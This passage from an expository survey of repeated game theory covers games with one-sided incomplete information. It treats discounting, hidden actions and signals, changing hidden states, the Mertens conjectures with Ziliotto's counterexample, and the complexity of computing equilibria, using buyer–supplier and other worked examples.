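Messages and early losses don't reduce payoffs in a uniform equilibrium, but they do reduce the payoffs of players who discount the future, however patient those players are. Exact equilibria between patient players may therefore have different payoffs from uniform equilibria.

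*Some Asymptotic Results in Discounted Repeated Games of One-Sided Incomplete Information* (Cripps and Thomas, 2000) studies games in which the uninformed player's payoffs do not depend on the type. Jonathan Shalev showed in 1994 that, without discounting, every equilibrium payoff in such games can come from a joint plan that reveals the type at once. One of Cripps and Thomas's examples has an ordinary type and a type I will call stubborn, which in its simplest version cares only about playing Top.

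| Actions | Ordinary type | Stubborn type | Uninformed player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, Left | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Top, Right | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom, Left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom, Right | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The stubborn type can secure 1 by always playing Top, so the agreed play for that type must be Top at almost every stage. The uninformed player can secure 3/4, so that play must also include Left at least three quarters of the time. An ordinary type that pretends to be stubborn therefore earns at least $3\times\frac34=2.25$. Every uniform equilibrium must give the ordinary type this much, even if the stubborn type has probability one in a million. If the stubborn type were impossible, the ordinary type could get as little as 0.75.

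With equal discounting, the ordinary type's payoff can fall close to 0.75 even when the stubborn type has a probability of 1/4. The equilibrium is easiest to construct backwards. It ends with Top and Left forever, which gives the ordinary type 3 and the uninformed player 1. Before that, the players choose Top and Right, which gives both of them 0, for long enough that, from the start of this phase, the ordinary type gets 2.25 and the uninformed player gets 0.75, the least the uninformed player will accept.

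An earlier stage can be added at which the ordinary type may reveal itself by playing Bottom, with an overall probability of 1/2. If it does, later play is worth 2.25 to the ordinary type, as before, and 1.75 to the uninformed player, whose expected payoff rises to 1.25. The players can then play Top and Right more often, which lowers the ordinary type's payoff to 1.35 and the uninformed player's to 0.75. A second stage of this kind raises the uninformed player's payoff to 1.7, which allows enough further play of Top and Right to lower the ordinary type's payoff to 0.75.

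In this equilibrium the uninformed player earns only about 0.25 against the stubborn type and makes up for it against the ordinary one. A uniform equilibrium does not allow this, because a player who earned less than 0.75 against one type forever would eventually work out which type it was and stop cooperating. Pęski (2008), in *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side*, traces the general difference to this point. Without discounting, the uninformed player must do well enough against each type separately, whereas with discounting it is sufficient to do well enough on average.

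For two types and equally patient players, Pęski showed that the limiting set of discounted payoffs contains the undiscounted set and is typically larger. The result requires that the equilibria leave some room to adjust both types' payoffs. The 2014 paper extends this to more types and to some games with hidden types on both sides. It also gives an algorithm that finds all the payoffs by alternating between phases that reveal nothing and stages that reveal something. Equilibria with finitely many revealing stages can approximate every payoff arbitrarily closely, unlike in Hart's general case. But in Pęski's model of bargaining between a firm and a labour union, some efficient equilibria need arbitrarily many such stages.

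The payoff sets come closer together if the informed player is far more patient than the uninformed one. Cripps and Thomas proved that the informed player's payoffs must then nearly satisfy Shalev's conditions, because the uninformed player learns to predict the other's play within a bounded number of stages, and those stages barely affect a very patient player's payoff. The pattern is reversed in zero-sum games. Cripps and Thomas cite a result by Ehud Lehrer and Leeat Yariv that the payoffs converge to the undiscounted value when both players become equally patient, but may not when the informed player is infinitely more patient.

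Pęski's results and those of Cripps and Thomas assume that the players know their own payoffs, so they do not cover games like the one between the adviser and the client, where the client's payoffs depend on what the adviser knows.

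## What survives when the players cannot see each other's actions?

In zero-sum games with a fixed type that one player knows, the Aumann–Maschler theorem still holds. Renault reports that $\operatorname{cav}u(p)$ is the uniform value under every signalling rule, including rules whose signals depend on the type. Only the definition of $u$ changes. General-sum games are harder, and it is still unknown whether they all have a uniform equilibrium.

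### Hiding the type behind signals

When the uninformed player sees every action, the informed player can hide the type only by ignoring it. When the uninformed player sees only signals, the types may behave differently as long as their signals look the same. Let $x^k$ be the mixed action of type $k$, and let $Q(k,x^k,j)$ be the distribution of the uninformed player's signal when the uninformed player chooses $j$. The strategy is non-revealing at belief $p$ if

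$$Q(k,x^k,j)=Q(k',x^{k'},j)$$

for every action $j$ and every two types $k$ and $k'$ with positive probability. The belief then never moves. If $NR(p)$ is the set of these strategies, the new $u$ is

$$u(p)=\max_{x\in NR(p)}\;\min_{y}\;\sum_k p^k\,G^k(x^k,y).$$

The buyer-supplier game is not zero-sum, but it has signals of this kind. A reliable supplier can produce any fault rate from 10% to 40%, and an unreliable one any rate from 40% to 70%. The only non-revealing strategy is therefore to coast if reliable and work hard if unreliable. If a reliable supplier that coasts had a fault rate of 30%, the ranges would not overlap and no non-revealing strategy would exist. In a zero-sum game with non-overlapping ranges, $u(p)$ is set to $-\infty$ for every belief strictly between 0 and 1, and $\operatorname{cav}u$ is the straight line between $u(0)$ and $u(1)$, because the informed player cannot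 avoid revealing the type in the long run.

Private signals also hide the uninformed player's belief from the informed player, but in the zero-sum case this does not reduce the payoff the informed player can guarantee. The informed player runs the opening lottery privately and then, at every stage, plays the best non-revealing strategy for the resulting belief $p_s$. An opponent who heard the lottery's result would hold the belief $p_s$ throughout and could not push the average payoff below $u(p_s)$. An opponent who did not hear it can do no better. The informed player needs no signals to carry out this strategy.

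The uninformed player has more trouble, because the strategy from the previous section requires knowing what each type would have earned, which depends on the rows the informed player chose. Elon Kohlberg extended that strategy to games with signals in 1975, and Mertens, Sorin and Zamir later covered random signals. Learning can be slower with signals. In the worst case, the gap between the $T$-stage value and its limit shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ if the players see actions and like $1/T^{1/3}$ if they see signals that do not depend on the type.

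A rough calculation shows where the cube root comes from. Suppose the uninformed player learns only by inspecting, which lowers its payoff, and inspects in a share $\varepsilon$ of the stages. The inspections lower its average payoff by about $\varepsilon$ per stage. They yield about $\varepsilon T$ useful signals, so the informed player can still gain about $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon T}$ per stage by using the type. The sum of these two amounts is smallest when $\varepsilon$ is of the order $1/T^{1/3}$, and is then of that order too.

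### A jump from 1/2 to 1/4

In game A from the previous section, the informed player gets 1 from Top against Left if the type is red, 1 from Bottom against Right if the type is blue, and 0 otherwise. The uninformed player therefore tries to guess the type, playing Right if the guess is red and Left if it is blue. If the uninformed player sees the rows and the prior is 1/2, the informed player does best to toss a coin between Top and Bottom at every stage, and the value is 1/4.

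If the uninformed player receives no signal, every strategy is non-revealing. The informed player can always choose Top when the type is red and Bottom when it is blue, which earns $p$ against Left and $1-p$ against Right. So $u(p)=\min\{p,1-p\}$, and the value at $p=1/2$ is 1/2.

Now suppose the uninformed player receives a signal that matches the row with probability $\theta>1/2$. A type that plays Top with probability $x$ produces the signal "Top" with probability

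$$1-\theta+(2\theta-1)\,x.$$

Two types produce the same signals only if they use the same $x$, so the informed player can hide the type only by ignoring it. This makes $u(p)=p(1-p)$ again, and the value is 1/4. The value is the same whether the signal is right 51% of the time or always, but it jumps to 1/2 when the accuracy falls to exactly 50%.

Short games have no such jump. The table gives the informed player's average payoff when the signal is 51% accurate and the uninformed player makes the best possible guess from all the signals so far.

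| Number of stages | Always using the type | Always tossing a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

An informed player who always uses the type earns 1 whenever the uninformed player guesses wrong. The uninformed player guesses right only about 58% of the time after 100 signals, but about 98% of the time after 10,000. Using the type beats tossing a coin in games of up to about 2,700 stages.

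The argument that bounded the $T$-stage value in the previous section still works. With a signal of accuracy $\theta$, any difference between the types' behaviour moves the belief only $2\theta-1$ times as far as it would if the uninformed player saw the row. The informed player can therefore exploit the type for longer, and the bound becomes

$$v_T\le\frac14+\frac{1}{(2\theta-1)\sqrt T}.$$

With 51% accuracy, it takes 25 million stages to guarantee a value within 0.01 of 1/4, compared with 10,000 for perfect signals.

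The value of a game with a fixed number of stages changes continuously with $\theta$. The uniform value jumps at $\theta = 1/2$ because the number of stages needed to come close to it grows without limit as $\theta$ approaches 1/2. For a game of 100 stages with a 51% signal, the uniform value for a useless signal, 1/2, is a much better prediction than the uniform value for the 51% signal, 1/4. In the long run, though, mistaking a 51% signal for a useless one doubles the predicted payoff in game A. Neyman lists robustness to errors about transition probabilities as an open problem for stochastic games, a class that does not include game A.

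### Punishment needs detection

In general-sum games, unseen actions also weaken threats. In the earlier cooperation game, the players could sustain cooperation because they saw defections and could punish them. If neither player ever sees anything, a defector gains 1 at every stage and is never punished, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome in games of any length. Renault and Tomala (2011), in *General properties of long-run supergames* (repeated games without hidden types), make the same point about a similar game.

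An equilibrium must therefore make every undetectable deviation unprofitable. Deciding which deviations are undetectable is difficult because a deviation may leave the other player's signals unchanged and still deprive the deviator of information. Suppose one player is meant to watch the other, which slightly lowers the watcher's payoff, and the other can't see whether they do. The other player can sometimes choose at random between two actions that only a watcher can tell apart, and later expect a reply that depends on the choice. A player who has stopped watching has to guess the right reply, and will be wrong about half the time. Renault and Tomala credit Ehud Lehrer with noticing that players may follow an equilibrium for the information it gives them.

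Lehrer's papers of 1989 to 1992 began the study of patient players who do not see each other's actions. He characterised equilibrium payoffs in two-player games with signals, and in larger games where everyone learns which group of actions a player has chosen from, but not the exact action. In 2011, Renault and Tomala still called finding a general formula for the uniform equilibrium payoffs an open and difficult problem, even with two players.

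Hiding actions can also help the players. In one of Renault and Tomala's examples, each player picks 1, 2 or 3, and both earn nothing if the numbers match. Otherwise, the player whose number comes just before the other's in the circular order 1, 2, 3, 1 earns 2, and the other earns 1. In the only equilibrium of the one-stage game, both players choose at random and earn 1 on average. If the players see each other's numbers, repeating the game a fixed number of times does not create a better equilibrium.

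Suppose instead that they learn only whether the numbers matched. In a two-stage game, they can choose at random at first and then, if the numbers differed, each repeat their own. A player who picked 1 knows that the other will pick 2 or 3 with equal probability, and 1 is the best reply to that. Each player's expected payoff at the second stage is then 3/2, which raises the average over both stages to 7/6. The players correlate their choices through their private memories, which would be impossible if each knew exactly what the other had done.

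Without a hidden type, an equilibrium always exists, because the players can repeat an equilibrium of the one-stage game and ignore all signals. This construction usually fails when there is a hidden type, because the informed player's actions in the one-stage equilibrium reveal information about the type. The belief about the type then changes, and the old strategies are no longer best replies.

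### Where joint plans still work

Two extreme cases are settled. If the uninformed player's signals depend on neither the informed player's actions nor the type, the belief never changes, and repeating the one-stage equilibrium is again an equilibrium. If the players see every action, a joint plan always exists, by the 1995 theorem of Simon, Spież and Toruńczyk.

For a large class of games in between, Renault proved in *On two-player repeated games with lack of information on one side* (2000) that an equilibrium joint plan exists. In this class, signals depend on the actions but not on the type, and the working paper, *On Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Signals*, allows them to be private and random. If two of the informed player's actions lead to different signals, that player can spell out a message by repeating one action or the other many times. The message is reliable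 because the signals have the same distribution whichever type sends them. If all of the informed player's actions lead to the same signals, the uninformed player learns nothing and the first extreme case applies.

*Equilibrium existence and topology in some repeated games with incomplete information* (Simon, Spież and Toruńczyk, 2002) extended the result to signals that depend on the type, provided that the informed player can send distinct non-revealing signals. This requires at least two strategies that hide the type but produce different signals, so that the informed player can encode messages by choosing between them.

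The supplier has only one non-revealing strategy, so the buyer-supplier game does not meet this condition. Even so, an equilibrium is easy to construct. A reliable supplier works hard half the time, which gives a fault rate of 25%, and an unreliable one always works hard, which gives a rate of 40%. After 1,000 months the buyer counts the faults and treats the supplier as reliable if the rate is below 32%. The chance of misclassifying the supplier is less than one in a million. From then on, the buyer inspects a supplier it considers reliable with probability one third each month, and one it considers unreliable every month.

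An unreliable supplier would like to pass for a reliable one but can't get its fault rate below 40%. A reliable supplier could pass for an unreliable one, but would earn 8 a month instead of 8.67. Once the buyer has decided which type the supplier is, both sides play an equilibrium of the one-month game with a known type. The 1,000 months of testing have almost no effect on the long-run average.

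### The signalling conjecture

The natural conjecture is that an equilibrium exists for every signalling rule when the type is fixed and one player knows it. Schick, Spież and colleagues (2018), in *A parameterized version of the Borsuk-Ulam theorem*, call this the main conjecture in the field and say it is still open in full generality. No proof or counterexample seems to have appeared since.

The difficulty is that hidden actions limit what the informed player can communicate. When the players see actions, the informed player can spread the belief over any set of points that average to the prior. The supplier has far less choice because, over a long period, a fault rate below 40% proves that it is reliable, a rate above 40% proves that it is unreliable, and a rate of exactly 40% proves nothing. The supplier can therefore lead the buyer to certainty either way or to one belief in between,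 but it cannot dependably choose between two intermediate beliefs such as 0.3 and 0.8.

With more types, the informed player may be able to prove, for example, that the type is 1 or 2, or that it is 2 or 3, without revealing anything else. In Schick and colleagues' approach, a plan can use only a limited number of beliefs for each provable set of types. These beliefs must still average to the prior and give each type the same payoff at every belief where that type may end up. With fewer beliefs available, the problem comes closer to the original Borsuk–Ulam theorem, which allows only pairs of opposite points.

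Proving that the type belongs to a smaller set also starts a new game with fewer types, whose equilibrium payoffs depend on the belief at that moment. In general one cannot choose these payoffs to vary continuously with the belief. Simon, Spież and Toruńczyk use a weaker requirement, the spanning property. If the beliefs form an interval, it means roughly that the graph of the possible payoffs contains a connected piece stretching from one end of the interval to the other. *Myopic equilibria, the spanning property and subgame bundles* (2021) shows that if a finite game leads into further games whose payoffs have this property, the payoffs of the combined game have it too.

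Schick and colleagues prove a related result for families of Borsuk–Ulam problems: as the problem changes gradually, one can follow its solutions from one end of the family to the other. They also reduce the game-theoretic conjecture to two topological statements. They believed they could prove one, and the other was open. They add that any game can be converted into one that the 2002 theorem covers, with essentially the same payoffs, so economists have little need for the full conjecture.

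### When the uninformed player has a secret too

In the games so far, the uninformed player gets private evidence only during play, and the informed player can make that evidence worthless by using a non-revealing strategy. The informed player cannot do this to evidence that the other player received before the game began. *A 2-Person Game with Lack of Information on 1½ Sides* (Sorin and Zamir, 1985) shows that a game in which one player knows the type, but not what the other believes about it, may have no uniform value, even when the players see every action.

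In a game modelled on their example, the informed player either plays or passes at each stage, and passing is worth 0. At the same time, the uninformed player guesses whether the type is red or blue. If the informed player plays, the uninformed player loses 5 for a wrong guess and wins 3 for a right one. If both players knew that red and blue were equally likely at the start, the informed player could play at every stage and earn 1 on average without revealing anything.

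Suppose instead that chance first tosses a coin. After heads, the type is equally likely to be red or blue, and after tails it is always red. Only the uninformed player sees the coin, and only the informed player sees the type. An informed player who also saw the coin would average 1/2 by playing after heads and passing after tails. The uninformed player has no single strategy that holds the informed player below this average, because guessing differently after heads than after tails reveals the result of the toss.

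Yet the informed player can't secure more than 0. Consider an observer who knows the informed player's strategy and sees only the actions. The observer's belief in red starts at 3/4. As long as it is above 5/8, the uninformed player can always guess red, and the informed player loses on average by playing. To avoid this, the informed player must give evidence for blue through the actions. But an uninformed player who saw heads started from a belief of only 1/2, so evidence that lowers the observer's belief to 5/8 lowers this player's belief to about 0.36. Guessing blue is profitable at any belief below 3/8, and guessing red after tails is always right. The informed player therefore can't profit from playing at any belief. Since 0 and 1/2 differ, the game has no uniform value and no uniform equilibrium.

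Sorin and Zamir conclude that the results for one-sided information require the informed player to know both the type and what the other player initially believes about it. Their games are special cases of games with hidden types on both sides. Let $p$ and $q$ be the beliefs about the two players' types, and let $u(p,q)$ be the value when both players ignore their own types. Aumann, Maschler and Stearns showed that if the types are independent and the players see all actions, the most that player 1 can guarantee is

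$$\operatorname{cav}_p\operatorname{vex}_q u(p,q),$$

while the least to which player 2 can hold player 1 is $\operatorname{vex}_q\operatorname{cav}_p u(p,q)$. The subscript indicates which belief varies. A uniform value exists exactly when the two are equal, and in the example mentioned in the previous section they are $-1/4$ and 0.

Mertens and Zamir proved in 1971 that the limit of the $n$-stage values, which is also the limit of the discounted values, is the only function $f$ that satisfies both

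$$f=\operatorname{vex}_q\max\{u,f\}\quad\text{and}\quad f=\operatorname{cav}_p\min\{u,f\}.$$

Player 1 gains by revealing some information where $f$ is above $u$, and player 2 gains by doing so where $f$ is below $u$. These results also hold when the players cannot see each other's actions, provided that the signals do not depend on the types and $u$ accounts for all non-revealing strategies.

This limit is a good prediction only if both players know how long the game will last. Neyman showed in *The Value of Two-Person Zero-Sum Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (2012) that when the length is uncertain and the players have different information about it, a long game can have any value between the two guarantees. In the example, the value can be any number from $-1/4$ to 0, depending on what each player knows about when the game will end.

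Unseen actions can cause the same failure even when neither player starts with a secret. Renault describes games in which neither player knows the type, and after each stage both receive the same signal, which is either blank or reveals the type. The players' only private information is their own past actions, yet in some of these games the two guarantees differ, although the $n$-stage values still converge.

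## What happens when the hidden state changes during play?

Suppose the supplier's machines can break down and be repaired, and only the supplier knows their current condition. The buyer can then infer little about next month's batch from a run of faults two years ago. Information that the supplier reveals becomes outdated, so the supplier has less reason to hide it. The supplier may also decide when to repair the machines, so its actions can change the hidden state.

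Zero-sum games of this kind still have a uniform value if the state moves by chance alone, or if the informed player alone controls it. If both players can influence the state, the uniform value may not exist, even when both see every action.

### A state that moves by itself

Renault's *The value of Markov chain games with lack of information* lets the state in the Aumann–Maschler model follow a Markov chain, so the next state depends only on the present one, through fixed probabilities. The informed player sees each new state before acting, and both players see the actions. Renault proved in 2006 that every such game has a uniform value.

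For many chains, the proof that the uniform value exists is short. Suppose the state is red or blue and stays the same with probability 2/3 from one stage to the next. An uninformed player who is certain of red and learns nothing more believes in red with probability 2/3 after one stage, 5/9 after two and 0.502 after five. The informed player can therefore play the best strategy for an $N$-stage game, ignore the state for a few stages while the other's belief returns to about 1/2, and begin again. The uninformed player can also repeat the best $N$-stage strategy, forgetting everything between repetitions. Each secures nearly the $N$-stage value when $N$ is large, so the uniform value is the limit of these values and does not depend on the initial belief.

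In some chains, information about the state can also stay useful for ever. Suppose red and blue turn into each other as before, but a third state, green, never changes. An uninformed player who learns that the state is green will always know the state, but learning that it is red rather than blue soon stops being useful. If a chain strictly alternates between two states, one observation reveals every later state.

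Renault therefore calls a strategy non-revealing if it leaves the uninformed player's long-run forecast unchanged. Such a strategy may still depend on the current state. In the red and blue chain every strategy is non-revealing, and with a fixed type the definition reduces to Aumann and Maschler's. If $w$ is the value of the game when the informed player may use only non-revealing strategies, the uniform value is $\operatorname{cav}w$ at the initial long-run forecast.

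The value stays the same if the informed player sees the entire future sequence of states at the start, or never sees the uninformed player's actions. At each stage, the informed player can play optimally knowing only the current state and the uninformed player's belief about it.

### The price of persistence in game A

The function $w$ is the value of a game with infinitely many stages, so the formula rarely gives a number. Renault could not compute the value even for game A from the fixed-type section. In that game, the informed player earns 1 from Top against Left when the state is red and from Bottom against Right when it is blue.

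Hörner, Rosenberg and colleagues (2006), in *On a Markov Game with Incomplete Information*, solved game A for a range of chains. Let $p$ be the probability that the state stays the same. If $p=1/2$, each state is independent of the last, so the informed player can use it freely and earns 1/2. If $p=1$, the type is fixed and the value is 1/4. For $p$ between 1/2 and 2/3 the value is

$$v_p=\frac{p}{4p-1}.$$

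The informed player's optimal strategy depends only on $b$, the probability that the uninformed player currently assigns to red. When $b\ge 1/2$, the informed player plays Bottom if the state is blue. If it is red, they play Top with probability $(1-b)/b$ and Bottom otherwise. The uninformed player then loses 1 with probability $b\times(1-b)/b=1-b$ by playing Left, and with the same probability by playing Right. When $b<1/2$, the informed player plays Top if the state is red. If it is blue, they play Bottom with probability $b/(1-b)$ and Top otherwise. This strategy maximises the informed player's payoff at the current stage while keeping the uninformed player indifferent, and ignores later stages.

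With $p=2/3$ the belief moves between 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. At $b=1/2$ the informed player chooses the row that matches the state, which earns 1/2 and moves the next belief to 2/3 or 1/3. At either of those beliefs the informed player earns 1/3. The next belief is 1/2 with probability 2/3; otherwise the state is revealed and the next belief equals the current one. In the long run the belief is 1/2 in two-fifths of the stages, so the average payoff is $\frac25\times\frac12+\frac35\times\frac13=0.4$.

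The uninformed player can hold the informed player to $p/(4p-1)$ for every $p\ge1/2$ by remembering only the last row. After Top they play Right with probability $2p/(4p-1)$, and after Bottom they play Left with the same probability, which is 0.8 when $p=2/3$. When the state is more persistent, they can do better with a longer memory.

Bressaud and Quas (2014), in *Dynamical Analysis of a Repeated Game with Incomplete Information*, proved that the informed player's strategy remains optimal up to $p=0.719$. The uninformed player's matching strategy depends on every row played since the last one that revealed the state, which may have been any number of stages ago. They also found that the informed player can do better when $p$ is about 0.7328. They expect the strategy to fail in general beyond that point, with exceptions such as $p\approx0.7589$, where Hörner and colleagues had already shown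 that it is optimal.

The table combines these results. The figures for 0.7 and 0.75 come from evaluating Hörner and colleagues' formulas for what the two strategies secure.

| Probability that the state stays the same | Value of game A |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.429 |
| 0.667 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.380 |
| 0.75 | between 0.353 and 0.375 |
| 0.759 | 0.348 |
| 1 | 0.25 |

Values below 0.5 mirror those above it, because a state that nearly always switches is as predictable as one that nearly always stays.

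### Revealing again and again

One lottery before play begins is enough if the type is fixed, but if the state changes during play, the uninformed player's belief drifts and the informed player may have to keep correcting it.

In game B, the informed player earns 1 by hiding when the belief in red is 3/4 or 1/4, and nothing when it is 1/2. Suppose the state switches with probability 0.01 at each stage. A belief of 3/4 falls to 0.745 by the next stage, and without new information it would keep falling towards 1/2. To prevent this, an informed player who has been playing Top changes to Bottom with probability 0.3% if the state is red and 2.9% if it is blue. By Bayes' rule, the belief returns to exactly 3/4 after another Top and moves to 1/4 after the rare Bottom. At 1/4, the informed player uses the mirror image of this strategy. This earns the informed player at least 1 per stage against every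 column.

Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan (2019), in *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, show that this pattern is general for two states and very short stages. The beliefs divide into intervals. In some of them the informed player reveals nothing and lets the belief drift. The others have low payoffs, and the informed player keeps the belief out of them by holding it at one end until it jumps to the other. While the informed player reveals nothing, the value $v(b)$ satisfies

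$$v(b)=u(b)+\frac{(b^*-b)\,v'(b)}{\mu},$$

where $u(b)$ is the payoff from ignoring the state, $b^*$ is the belief towards which the drift leads, and $\mu$ is the discount rate divided by the total rate of switching. The second term is what the drift adds to or takes from the current payoff. Their algorithm finds the boundaries of the intervals in finitely many steps. In game A it is best to reveal nothing at any belief, so the value tends to 1/4 when the two states are equally likely in the long run and the players are patient.

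### When the informed player moves the state

*The value of Repeated Games with an informed controller* (Renault, 2008) studies games in which the informed player controls the state. It shows that every finite zero-sum game of this kind has a uniform value if the informed player can always work out the current state and the uninformed player's signal, and if the uninformed player's actions affect neither the next state nor that player's next signal.

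The proof simplifies the game in two steps. First, it replaces the state with the uninformed player's belief about it, which the informed player can compute, and treats the informed player as choosing a mixed action for every possible state. The result is a game with a visible but continuous state. Second, it removes the uninformed player, whose actions change only the current payoff and who can therefore do no better than minimise it at each stage.

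That leaves a planning problem for one person, who chooses how the belief should move. In such a problem the best plan might still change with the horizon. To exclude this, Renault considers a planner who first has $m$ stages to prepare and is then judged by the worst of the averages over the next 1, 2, ..., $n$ stages. Since there are finitely many states, the possible beliefs form a bounded set of finite dimension, and nearby beliefs give nearly the same result for all $m$ and $n$ at once. This is enough for a uniform value to exist. If $v_{m,n}$ is the value of the game when only stages $m+1$ to $m+n$ count, the uniform value is

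$$\inf_n\,\sup_m\,v_{m,n}=\sup_m\,\inf_n\,v_{m,n}.$$

### Values that never settle

In 1986 Mertens conjectured that in every finite zero-sum game, with any kind of signals, the discounted and $n$-stage values converge to a common limit as the players become patient or the game becomes long. He also conjectured that a player who observes everything the other observes can secure this limit with one strategy for all long horizons. Results for many classes of games supported both conjectures, but Ziliotto (2013), in *Zero-sum repeated games*, disproved them with a game that has seven states and two actions per player. Both players in this game see all actions and payoffs and receive the same signals, so they always share the same belief.

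The game is always in one of two regions. In the upper region player 1 earns 1 per stage and only player 2's actions matter, while in the lower region player 1 earns 0 and only player 1's actions matter. The player in control therefore wants to leave, and at each stage can either wait or quit. Each region has a hidden trap, which is on when the game enters the region. Quitting while the trap is on locks the game in that region forever, but quitting while it is off moves the game to the other region.

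Waiting works like a public coin toss. In the lower region, heads halves the probability that the trap is set, and tails sets it again. After $n$ heads in a row, the risk of quitting is $2^{-n}$. The upper region works the same way, except that the risk falls only at every second head, by a factor of four. There, player 2 can choose a risk of 1/4, 1/16 or 1/64 but never 1/2, 1/8 or 1/32.

A run of $n$ heads takes about $2^{n+1}$ tosses on average. With discount rate $\lambda$, getting the risk down to $r$ therefore costs about $2\lambda/r$ in delay, and the total loss is about

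$$r+\frac{2\lambda}{r}.$$

This is smallest at $r=\sqrt{2\lambda}$. When $\lambda$ is small and the game starts in the upper region, its value is close to $L_2/(L_1+L_2)$, where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the two players' losses.

At $\lambda=1/512$ the ideal risk is 1/16, which both players can choose, so their losses are equal and the formula gives 1/2. At $\lambda=1/2048$ the ideal risk is 1/32. Player 1 can choose it, but player 2's nearest choices are 1/16 and 1/64, and either one raises the loss by a quarter. The formula then gives $2.5/4.5=5/9$. Each further division of $\lambda$ by four switches between the two cases, so the values keep oscillating between 1/2 and 5/9.

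Vigeral had already found a stochastic game with infinitely many actions whose values do not converge. The game here is finite, but it has infinitely many levels of risk because the belief about the trap can take infinitely many values. If the players could see the trap, the game would have a uniform value by the Mertens–Neyman theorem.

The $n$-stage values of this game do not converge either, since Ziliotto later proved that in finite games with signals they converge uniformly if and only if the discounted values do. In a variant with coarser choices of risk, where player 1's risk falls only at every third head and player 2's only at every sixth, the values oscillate more widely, between 1/2 and about 0.80. Ziliotto also adapted the example to a game where one player sees the state and the other gets no signal about it. There the uninformed player can also influence the state, so the informed-controller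 theorem does not apply.

### Equilibrium payoffs that jump

The same construction leaves some general-sum games without a uniform equilibrium. *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* shows that in two-player stochastic games where both players see the state, one can always choose an equilibrium payoff for each discount rate so that the chosen payoffs converge. It then builds a symmetric hidden-state game, with 13 states and four actions per player, where no such choice is possible.

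In one version of this game, the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that give each player between 0.25 and 0.35 when the discount rate is in one set, and between 0.65 and 0.75 when it is in another. Both sets contain rates arbitrarily close to zero. A uniform equilibrium payoff would have to be close to equilibrium payoffs in both ranges, so none exists. Every discounted game still has many equilibria, but two very patient players who disagree slightly about the discount rate may expect very different payoffs.

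A mediator who sends the players private messages during play does not help, because the possible payoffs stay the same. Small changes to the payoffs do not help either, since in this version the result still holds after any change of up to 0.00125 in each stage payoff. It holds even though the players know their own payoffs at every stage and all signals are public.

### What restores the uniform value

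One way to restore it is to limit how often the state can change. Ziliotto (2021), in *Mertens conjectures in absorbing games with incomplete information*, proved Mertens's conjectures for games in which each player has a fixed private type and a visible state can change only once. In these games the limit value exists, and if only one player has a private type, that player can secure it with one strategy for all long horizons. Sorin's versions of the Big Match belong to this class, but they can lack a uniform value because the uninformed player may have no such strategy. Ziliotto also lists recursive games with one informed player, in which payoffs are zero until the game ends, among the classes for which the conjectures hold.

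Ziliotto now conjectures that irreversibility explains these results. Mertens's conjectures should hold if the hidden part of the state never returns to a value it has left, however the visible part changes. The counterexample lacks this property because the trap can be set again after any toss.

The second route is nearly the opposite. It requires so much movement that the players' beliefs forget where they started. Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition*, study zero-sum games where neither player sees the state and both see all actions and signals. They adapt a condition that Doeblin introduced for Markov chains. For every $\varepsilon>0$ there must be a number of stages $m$ and a probability $\delta>0$ with the following property. Whatever strategies the players use, there is a belief $\bar b$ such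 that

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\lVert b_m-\bar b\rVert\le\varepsilon\big)\ge\delta$$

from every initial belief, where $b_m$ is the belief at stage $m$. The belief thus has a real chance of ending up near a point that does not depend on where it began.

The condition holds, for example, if any state can follow any other under every pair of actions and every signal. It fails if the game has two states that nobody can leave, since a player who starts out certain of one never comes to believe in the other. This excludes the Big Match and Ziliotto's counterexample. Chatterjee and colleagues extended a looser forgetting condition from games without signals to games with them, and then found a game that satisfies the extended condition but has no uniform value.

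Under the Doeblin condition, every game has a uniform value that is the same for all initial beliefs. The proof replaces the game with a finite one that rounds the belief to a grid, lets the players remember everything that happens over a fixed number of stages, and then rounds again. If the two games are run side by side in long blocks, their beliefs very probably come close together early in each block, which keeps the rounding errors from accumulating as they normally would. The players can then use the same strategies in both games for the rest of the block, with nearly the same payoffs. The finite game has a uniform value by the Mertens–Neyman theorem, and its value converges as the grid becomes finer.

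If $m$ and $\delta$ can be computed for every $\varepsilon$, the proof also gives an algorithm for approximating the true value to within a known distance. The algorithm chooses a fine enough grid and solves the resulting finite game with existing methods. That game can be enormous. With two states, two actions per player and two signals, the grid that guarantees a rounding error of at most 0.1 comes with a memory of up to 39 stages, or about $10^{35}$ possible histories for each grid point.

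An algorithm can at best approximate the value. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every game that satisfies the condition and every number $x$, whether the value is greater than $x$. This holds even for games in which the players receive no signals.

### Unseen actions again

In most of these models, both players see every action. Games with unseen actions include models with observed actions as the special case where the signals reveal the actions, so they are at least as hard, and both counterexamples still apply. The positive results do not carry over as easily. Chatterjee and colleagues, for instance, treat the shared belief as a visible state, but players who see only private signals may have no shared belief.

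Two results cover unseen actions, both for zero-sum games in which one player sees the state. According to *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides* (2012), Neyman showed that a uniform value also exists in games where the state changes regardless of what the players do and they observe the actions imperfectly. Renault's theorem about the informed controller lets players observe signals instead of actions, as long as the informed player can work out what the uninformed player has seen. The supplier cannot do this, because after a month without a claim it does not know whether the batch was sound.

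## How hard is it to compute an equilibrium?

The existence proof for discounted games also gives a method for finding an approximate equilibrium, which is to cut the game off at a late stage, list every plan and search the resulting payoff table. For the buyer and supplier, this meant strategies with about $10^{26}$ entries. Whether a better method can avoid this search depends mostly on what each player observes.

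Complexity theorists call a method polynomial if its running time is at most a fixed power of the length of the game's description. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. A problem is hard for a class if one can efficiently convert every problem in the class into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

### One stage

Linear programming solves a one-stage, two-player zero-sum game in polynomial time. For general-sum games, computing an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even with two players. Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, credit this result to Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou and to Chen, Deng and Teng.

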